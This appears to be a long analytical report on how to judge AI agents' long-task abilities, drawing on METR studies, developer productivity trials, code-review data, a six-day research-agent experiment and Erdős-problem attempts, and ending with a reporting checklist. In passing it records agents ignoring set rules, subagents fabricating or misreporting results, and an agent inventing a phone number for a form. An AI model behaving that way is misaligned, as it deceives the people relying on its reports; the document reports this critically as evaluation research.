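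The two sources also count success differently. Nobody helps or interrupts METR's agents, whereas a researcher who sees an agent going wrong will probably step in after a few minutes. The task then doesn't count as unaided, even if the agent would have noticed the mistake itself. Anthropic's list of reasons for intervening also includes some that aren't corrections. The share of tasks that agents could have completed if left alone is therefore probably higher than the unaided rate and lower than the rate with help. For the longer tasks in October, it could be anywhere from 35% to over 70%.

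METR has not claimed that its horizons apply directly to ordinary work, and has listed many of the differences between its tasks and that work. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap, and says *AI 2027* expected one too. His criticism applies most strongly to people who extend METR's trend line into the future and treat the result as a forecast of what agents will do in an office or laboratory.

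Anthropic, however, thinks users give models too little freedom. If that is right, records of use will understate what models can do until people learn to delegate more. Too little freedom may explain some of the gap at Google or OpenAI, but not the jobs where an agent was free to finish and got the work wrong.

### Anthropic's records and METR's investigation

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure measures how the company divides its work, so an agent could lead a project and still need many corrections. Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length for its own research.

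In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that work requiring judgment will be as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, an assumption that OpenAI's uneven success rates give reason to doubt.

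METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, conducted about 15 interviews with staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimates that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

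METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the share at about 80%, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Both could be partly right, since a company can spend more on things other than training compute, such as staff, data or experiments.

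Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents working fully on their own. An agent that fails two long tasks out of three can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot and the researcher can fix the work. Agents that fail most long tasks could therefore still help a company double its rate of progress, so METR's finding does little to rebut Naam or to show how long an agent can work alone.

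Staff estimates of the benefit were much higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's progress wouldn't necessarily speed up by the same factor. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would take about half as long.

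METR (2026) had already raised similar objections in a May review of an Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey on the use of Claude provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Outsiders can't check most of the November findings. Anthropic had the right to redact the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster.

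METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its team disagreed about some of the evidence. METR also notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published. Success rates by task length, with and without human help, would reveal much less about how Anthropic trains its models than the evidence it removed. They would also be more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised for an afternoon.

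## Experiments and field studies that compare impressions with outcomes

Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but nobody had timed them doing the same kind of work without it. In early 2025, METR timed a different group of developers working with and without AI. Those developers thought AI was speeding them up, but it wasn't.

### Faster by feel, slower by the clock

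*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mostly on the easier tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

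Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers would have been wrong to think they had saved a fifth of their time. This mistake is easy to make partly because a developer who uses AI for a task never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

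The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, is about an hour, so the trial tested AI as a helper rather than as an agent working alone on long tasks. Becker and colleagues also examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards, so someone starting a new program might have had a different result.

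The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant to users' reports, because someone who says that a long run "worked" may mean that the result is good, that it saved time, or both. People can check the result by using it, but they can only guess at the time saved. We can't correct these guesses by subtracting 39 percentage points, because the error may differ in size or direction with other people and tools.

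### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% among the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% among the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

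METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Another developer avoided tasks that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20.

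Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 4 hours without AI, and that AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. A trial of all ten tasks should find a saving of 31%, but if the developer holds back the three on which AI helps most, the trial should find only 10%.

Other problems affected the timing. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred developers who would otherwise have accepted the restriction.

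METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates understate the benefit. That seems right. But developers' reluctance to give up AI shows only that they believe it helps, and the developers in the first trial believed that too. The best reason to give their belief more weight this time is that the tools had improved a great deal and developers had spent longer learning what they were good for.

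The trial provides very little evidence about multi-hour delegation, because developers kept out the kind of job that an agent can do in 2 hours and a person in 20. A user who reports saving two days on such a job may well be right, and METR's figures of 4% and 18% aren't evidence against that.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

METR's trials measured time. In March, METR (2026) published a study of quality, which examined whether the people in charge of a project would accept code that had passed its tests. AI agents wrote the code to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Automated tests determine whether each fix works.

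METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, who worked on three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted months or years earlier.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had already been merged. Reviewers differ, and a change accepted one day may be sent back for revision on another. METR therefore divides the AI acceptance rates by 68%.

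METR's averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate is about 56%, so maintainers would still have rejected about 44%, which METR describes as roughly half.

Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the additional passing changes had poor code quality, so the acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

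OpenAI points out that tests written for one fix can also reject a different fix that is just as good, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the whole benchmark "flawed". METR checked for such errors by giving the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid change. In any case, overly strict tests can't explain why maintainers turned down changes that had passed.

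The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human developers usually can. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and they might have fixed many of the faults after a round of feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, and later models may do better.

These weren't multi-hour jobs either. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. A long run may change thousands of lines and give the agent many more chances to ignore a project's standards, but it also gives the agent more time to correct its own mistakes. If a user says a run worked because all the tests passed, the study is a reason to ask whether anyone who knows the project has read the code.

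*On Autopilot?* (January 2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it becomes part of the program. About two thirds of those written with AI came from people who didn't own any of the code, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A report that a project merged a change is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, unless we know that someone reviewed it.

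### A company that doubled its output

One company's records show how code review can change as agents write more of the code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

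The company reached its target in the tenth month. Merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times the earlier level. For most of their analysis, He and colleagues instead count the pull requests each active developer proposed, merged or not. This count rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

Not all of this increase came from AI. Developers might have produced more anyway, perhaps because they knew the company was measuring their output. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use.

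This estimate is less certain than it looks. Two other statistical methods, which compare each new user only with people who hadn't yet started, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows over time, which is plausible. But heavy use may partly result from high output, since developers who write more code have more occasions to use AI.

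The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The developers were therefore producing more code, although the figures don't show how useful it was.

The company had far less capacity to check the code than to write it. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of people reviewing them to only 1.5 times. Automatic reviewers filled much of the gap:

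| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Number per developer with a written human comment | About 8 | About 9 |
| Number per developer with no human review | About 2 | About 14 |

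The last two rows follow from the others. People commented on about as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about sixfold. Both before and after, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the records can't show whether they did.

The faster output didn't lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, but this measure only covers faults that someone noticed and fixed by removing the change. It would miss regressions repaired with new code, as Bun's were. At the company in this study, pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs that people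 finally had time for or new ones from AI-written code.

The gain was also larger in newer code. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that METR found in mature projects, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

The study covers the period of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It doesn't record how long tasks or runs lasted, but developers proposed about three pull requests per active day, so most pull requests were probably much smaller than a day's work. The company had set no spending limits, and its bill for Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

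A user at this company could truthfully say that an agent's work had passed the tests and review and gone into the product. By the end of the study, though, there was about a one in three chance that no person had reviewed that work.

### From written code to released software

After code is merged, someone still has to turn it into a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the increase in coding remains after these later steps. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, who had adopted one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task and work on it alone.

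The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A comparison with developers in the same year would have been less reliable, because many of them were probably using AI without any public sign of it. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

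Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work alone as well. The further the measure is from writing code, the smaller the increase:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
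| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the new stage, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to release. If the earlier output grows by a factor of A and the effort stays the same, the new stage's output grows by:

gain = [θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

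Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, and σ is how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because people would have no more time to deal with it.

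The model fits the pattern but doesn't prove that human effort is the cause. Developers may have used agents to make more experiments and personal tools that they never meant to release. The percentages are also averages across developers, so each developer counts equally, however much they do. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 11%.

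Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen in any of them. More of the new apps have almost no users. Either many of them aren't very good or people need more time to find them, but the data don't show which.

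The developers who adopted agents did so in 2025, when the leading models ranged from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Some probably gave their agents jobs lasting hours, but the study doesn't measure how long tasks took. It also leaves out software that companies use internally, so it wouldn't count a product like the one OpenAI's team built for its colleagues.

These results matter most to an individual user who wanted to publish something. An agent may have built a working app overnight, as its owner reports, but the app may still be far from release. If the owner only wanted a tool for their own use, the low number of releases isn't evidence that the run failed.

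### Six days on an unpublished research question

Unlike the studies above, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both gave agents long jobs and had experts judge the results, though they used only two jobs. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents tried to answer the questions and write their own papers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as if for the conference.

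One question was whether a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numerical values. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse, but not when the difference is harmless.

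Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional money for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and start subagents. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The people running the study stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the harness, add a sixth day and ask for clearer writing.

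The original researchers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the problems arose in the work that followed.

The agent working on personas had planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five. The other tried several signals that might set off the alarm, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents relied heavily on small or artificial datasets, so an idea could fail because the test was too weak to show that it worked.

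The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agent's own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of designing a better experiment or starting again. This shows a limit to having one model review another's work, as several users described earlier did. The agent may fail to fix a serious problem even after a reviewer identifies it. We also can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because it might have rejected a good paper too.

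Other failures resemble those in users' reports. The agents ignored the rules on how long to explore and how many pages to write. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, even though they could check the balance at any time and knew that their papers weren't good enough. They were honest about this. One agent reported that it had finished and rated its own paper a "weak reject". Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

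Kirgis and colleagues had also asked twelve collaborators, who study AI for a living, for predictions before showing them any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents didn't.

The harness may have hurt the agents' performance, because a bug in it crashed sessions and erased some of the agents' context 14 times in the alarm run and 5 times in the persona run. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

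There are stronger reasons for caution. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harder on a different approach. The core team says it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, and the original researchers had needed much longer. The study therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a high standard, but not how they compare with a person working to the same deadline.

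It also covers only two questions and models from the middle of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and stronger models have come out since. In METR's November exercise, its staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which suggests that the weakness hasn't disappeared.

The same team had earlier set up an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 that built and released an iPhone app by itself. A user can open an app and see whether it does what they wanted. The research runs also produced work that looked finished, with a full paper, working code and reproducible results. Someone who didn't know the subject might easily have said that the runs had succeeded. The graders could tell they hadn't because they had spent months on the same questions. People usually hope to avoid that work by giving the job to an agent.

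## What an informal report can and cannot establish

Someone reading a post about an agent that built a program overnight usually doesn't know how many runs there were, what each cost or when anyone intervened, whereas the experts who rejected the two research papers had all this information.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) breaks a claim about AI's abilities into six parts: the tool, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the tasks, the success rate and the quality of the work. A post about a successful run usually names the tool and the task but omits most of the rest. Several of the examples below come from mathematics because researchers there have counted failures as well as successes.

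### What one success proves

If an agent did a job once and someone has checked the result properly, then that model can do that job with that harness, budget and amount of help, even if later attempts fail. But we can learn very little from one success about how often the agent would succeed.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured how often. They picked 68 conjectures, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had settled by August 2026. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours and no human help. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups:

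| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | | |

Astra solved #74 every time and #571 once in three tries, but an announcement of either proof would have looked much the same.

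The cost of a success can mislead in the same way. Astra's two solutions in the main test cost $218 and $247. With the 66 failures included, each solution cost about $10,000, more than 40 times as much. A user who says a program cost $50 in tokens may likewise have left out the runs they abandoned.

Success on one task is also a poor guide to performance on others, even similar ones. Bloom chose all 68 conjectures for being difficult and interesting, yet Astra's results ranged from six out of six to none. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a benchmark score is an inference, because it depends on a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. Someone who concludes that an agent could build a payroll system because it built a game is assuming that the two jobs need the same abilities.

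### Five successes in a row

Suppose a user reports that an agent completed all five of the long jobs they gave it. If the agent's true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.55. So five straight successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 55%.

By the same method, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%, and ten successes in a row rule out rates below 74%. Ruling out rates below 95% takes 59 in a row. Few people have given one model 59 multi-hour jobs, and a newer model would probably be released before they finished.

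The calculation assumes that the jobs are equally hard, that the result of one doesn't affect the next, and that the user would have reported the five jobs however they turned out. The last assumption is often false. If 1,000 people each give five jobs to an agent that succeeds half the time, about 31 of them will see five successes by luck, and they will have the most impressive results to report.

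### What a failure proves

A failed run shows even less about what the model can do, because the prompt, the harness, the budget or bad luck may have caused the failure. Anyone who had made only the two failed attempts at #571 could have honestly reported that Astra couldn't solve it. In that test, a model could also fail after finding a correct argument, because it couldn't write the argument in Lean.

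In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that agents often fail because of obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a limit on requests or a test designed to keep bots out of a website. Their own agent built and published an iPhone app, but at one point it couldn't find login details it had already been given. It asked for help, found a stored key and continued. If nobody had answered, the run might have stalled, and a report might have said that agents can't publish apps.

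If a model fails a task once, its true success rate could still be as high as 95%, at the 95% confidence level. After three failures in a row, it could still be as high as 63%. A large number of failures is stronger evidence. Astra's 172 failures on the 56 conjectures suggest that its average chance of success on those attempts was below 2%.

A report of a user's failure can still be useful to people who would work the same way. If a competent developer gives an agent an ordinary prompt and gets an unusable program, people who prompt it similarly should expect some results like that, even if an expert could have got a better program from the same model.

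### Which results people publish

Suppose 1,000 people give an agent the same kind of job and 10% succeed. Half of the 100 who succeed write about it, which makes 50 reports. Only 5% of the 900 who fail do, which makes 45. So 53% of the published reports describe a success, although only 10% of the attempts were successful. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates:

| True success rate | Successes published | Failures published | Successes as a share of reports |
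|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 90% | 450 | 5 | 99% |

People in this example are ten times as likely to publish a success as a failure, which multiplies the odds of success among published reports by ten. Readers could calculate the true success rate if they knew this factor, but nobody knows the real factor, and it varies. A spectacular failure, such as a deleted database, may attract more attention than an ordinary success, and then the reports would make agents look worse than they are.

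Selective publication also makes it hard to see progress. Suppose users are ten times as likely to report a success as a failure. If an agent's success rate rose from 50% to 90%, it would fail only a fifth as often, but the share of successes among the reports would rise only from 91% to 99%. Counting success stories doesn't help much either. Fifty could come from 1,000 people with a 10% success rate or 10,000 people with a 1% success rate, so the number can grow just because more people are using agents.

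In medicine, published reports can be extremely skewed toward successes. *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014), a review of the value of reports on single patients, cites a study of 435 such reports in dentistry, 99.1% of which were clearly positive. If dentists were ten times as likely to publish a success as a failure, the true success rate would have been about 92%. If they were a hundred times as likely, it would have been about 52%.

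The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI, in which 1 to 2% succeeded. Only the successes went viral, so readers who saw just the announcements would not have known how rare they were. Those attempts used older models, and newer ones may do better.

The best remedy for selective reporting is to decide what to report before knowing the result. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of conjectures first and published the outcome for every one. A user can do something similar by announcing a job before starting it, or by describing their last ten long jobs instead of their best one.

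### Help that nobody wrote down

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells this history as a warning to people who study whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected impressive examples like this without asking how often an ape would produce one by chance.

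The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to prove that his chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. He recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and the videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

People who use agents can give the same kind of help without noticing. A user who asks "Are you sure about the database?" tells the agent where to look for a mistake, but may later remember the agent finding the error on its own. Memory of a long session is unreliable, so users can correct for this by saving the transcript and listing every message they sent after the start, with the reason for each.

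Kapoor and colleagues' app needed five interventions. They attribute four to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness, and one, over lost login details, to the agent. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the harness was a judgment call. They published the full logs, so readers who disagree can do their own count.

### How hard the job was, and who had done it before

Most users who say that an agent saved them three weeks of work are guessing. A related mistake is to judge a problem's difficulty by its age. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* relays Tao's warning that an Erdős problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Likewise, a feature that has been on a developer's to-do list for two years might take only two days to build.

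Users can better estimate how long a job would take a person by writing down a range before the run and asking someone who has built something similar to do the same. They can also time themselves doing a small part of the job by hand. Timing a person on the whole job is still better than any of these methods, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had just finished.

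The same article reports that AI has several times "solved" a problem listed as open, and someone later found that the solution had already been published. In those cases, the model may have reproduced a proof from its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions can range from copying a known proof to combining known techniques in a new way, and that it can be hard to judge where a solution falls in that range.

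A project called First Proof avoids the problem by using questions whose answers exist but have never been posted online. According to Tao, mathematicians contributed ten such questions to its second round, and expert referees marked the solutions from four AI systems. At least one solution passed for seven of the ten questions, and the cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per question.

Most users don't need to look for earlier examples. If someone wants an ordinary booking system, it hardly matters that the model was trained on many others, because the next customer's system will be much like them too. But when people cite the result as evidence that agents can do something original, the report should name the closest existing program or solution the writer could find.

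### Weak checks and late discoveries

Apple reviewed and approved the app that Kapoor and colleagues' agent built, but the app's sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form. So app store approval cited in a report is weak evidence of an app's quality.

Sometimes the person reporting a success can't judge it. Tao writes that dozens of AI-generated proofs have appeared on a website that collects Erdős problems, and that in several cases the submitter said they weren't qualified to check the proof. Similarly, a non-programmer who publishes a program written by an agent isn't qualified to check the code.

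A report should say who checked the result, what they know about the subject, and whether they used any test that the agent didn't write. Lean is about as strict as a check can be, but it guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Bloom still had to read the statements an AI system had translated into Lean to check that they meant the same as the original problems. In software, the equivalent is checking that the tests describe what the user wanted.

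Some faults take time to appear, as users of the rewritten Bun found. The simplest remedy is to give the date of the last check and add a note after a month or two of real use. If nobody has used the program since the agent finished it, the report should say so.

### Who is reporting, and about which model

Several of the most detailed accounts of long runs come from companies that sell models or coding tools. These accounts can still be accurate, and the companies' employees often have the largest budgets and the earliest access. But a company can choose which of its experiments to write about, and disclosing its commercial interest doesn't tell readers how many it left out. Releasing the program and the logs helps more, because people with nothing to gain can then check them. After Cursor released the code for its browser, an outsider discovered that it didn't compile.

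Many reports also say what "AI" can or can't do without specifying which model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds this problem even in academic research, where a general claim may rest on one model with one set of options. A company's best model with its reasoning switched off is very different from the same model in a good harness. A useful report includes the exact model version, the settings, the harness and the date. Without them, readers can't tell whether a failure from six months ago would still happen.

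### Why informal reports are still worth reading

Doctors have argued for decades about whether medical journals should publish case reports, which describe single patients. In *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, Vandenbroucke (2008) ranks randomised trials first and case reports last for finding out whether a treatment works. He reverses the order for discovering something new, because discoveries usually begin when someone notices an odd case.

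This applies well to agents, mainly because informal reports arrive first. Willison published his impressions of Fable 5 after less than six hours of use. METR's tests take at least a week, and most of the surveys and experiments describe models that developers have since replaced.

Informal reports also cover work that tests such as coding benchmarks leave out. Kapoor and colleagues' agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait ten days for a decision. The run cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a way to check that cost $3 an hour instead of $35.

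Informal reports are especially useful for revealing new kinds of failure. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals. For drugs launched between 2000 and 2008, the share was 35%, though this covers just 26 drugs.

Vandenbroucke explains why case reports are more trustworthy about side effects than about benefits. Doctors choose a treatment according to how ill the patient is, which distorts any comparison between treated and untreated patients. They usually can't foresee a side effect, so it usually doesn't influence their choice. Similarly, users give agents jobs they expect to go well, which makes agents look more capable than they are. But users don't choose jobs expecting the agent to invent a phone number, so the choice of job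 distorts reports of such surprising failures less. People still choose which failures to publish.

*M-CARE* (2026) presents 20 cases of strange behaviour by AI systems in the format of medical case reports. Five of the first six concern the same agent, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. One of those five includes a count, which most anecdotes lack. The agent received 76 ambiguous instructions and never asked what any of them meant.

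Informal reports can show what a model achieves when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. This matters because something that takes an expert and a large budget today may soon be easy for everyone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat a $20,000 experiment such as Carlini's compiler hundreds of times to get an average. They also concede that the best case may be a poor guide to a typical attempt.

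Vandenbroucke makes an exception to his ranking when a treatment has a dramatic effect. The Bun rewrite is a comparable case, because it's clear without a control group that one engineer couldn't have translated half a million lines by hand in 11 days. A claim of a smaller effect, such as agents making a developer 20% faster, would still need a control group.

*Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, a guide for doctors, says that case reports can suggest hypotheses but shouldn't claim to establish that a treatment works or how common a problem is. Often nobody follows them up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for later studies of 56 suspected side effects and found no study that confirmed any of them and one that found no link. Reports about AI agents are easier to check than reports about drugs, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat a run if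 the original report explains how.

### What a useful report should state

Much of this fits into a short list:

- **Task:** what the agent had to do, and what counted as finished, as decided beforehand
- **System:** the model version, settings, harness and date
- **Starting material:** the design document, existing code and tests, and the closest existing solution
- **Attempts:** how many there were, including abandoned ones, and what they all cost together
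- **Time:** the run time, the longest unattended stretch and the user's own hours, given separately
- **Help:** every intervention and the reason for it
- **Checks:** who checked the result and how, what was wrong, and what turned up later
- **Comparison:** who estimated the human-equivalent time, and on what basis
- **Interest:** what the writer gains if the run looks successful

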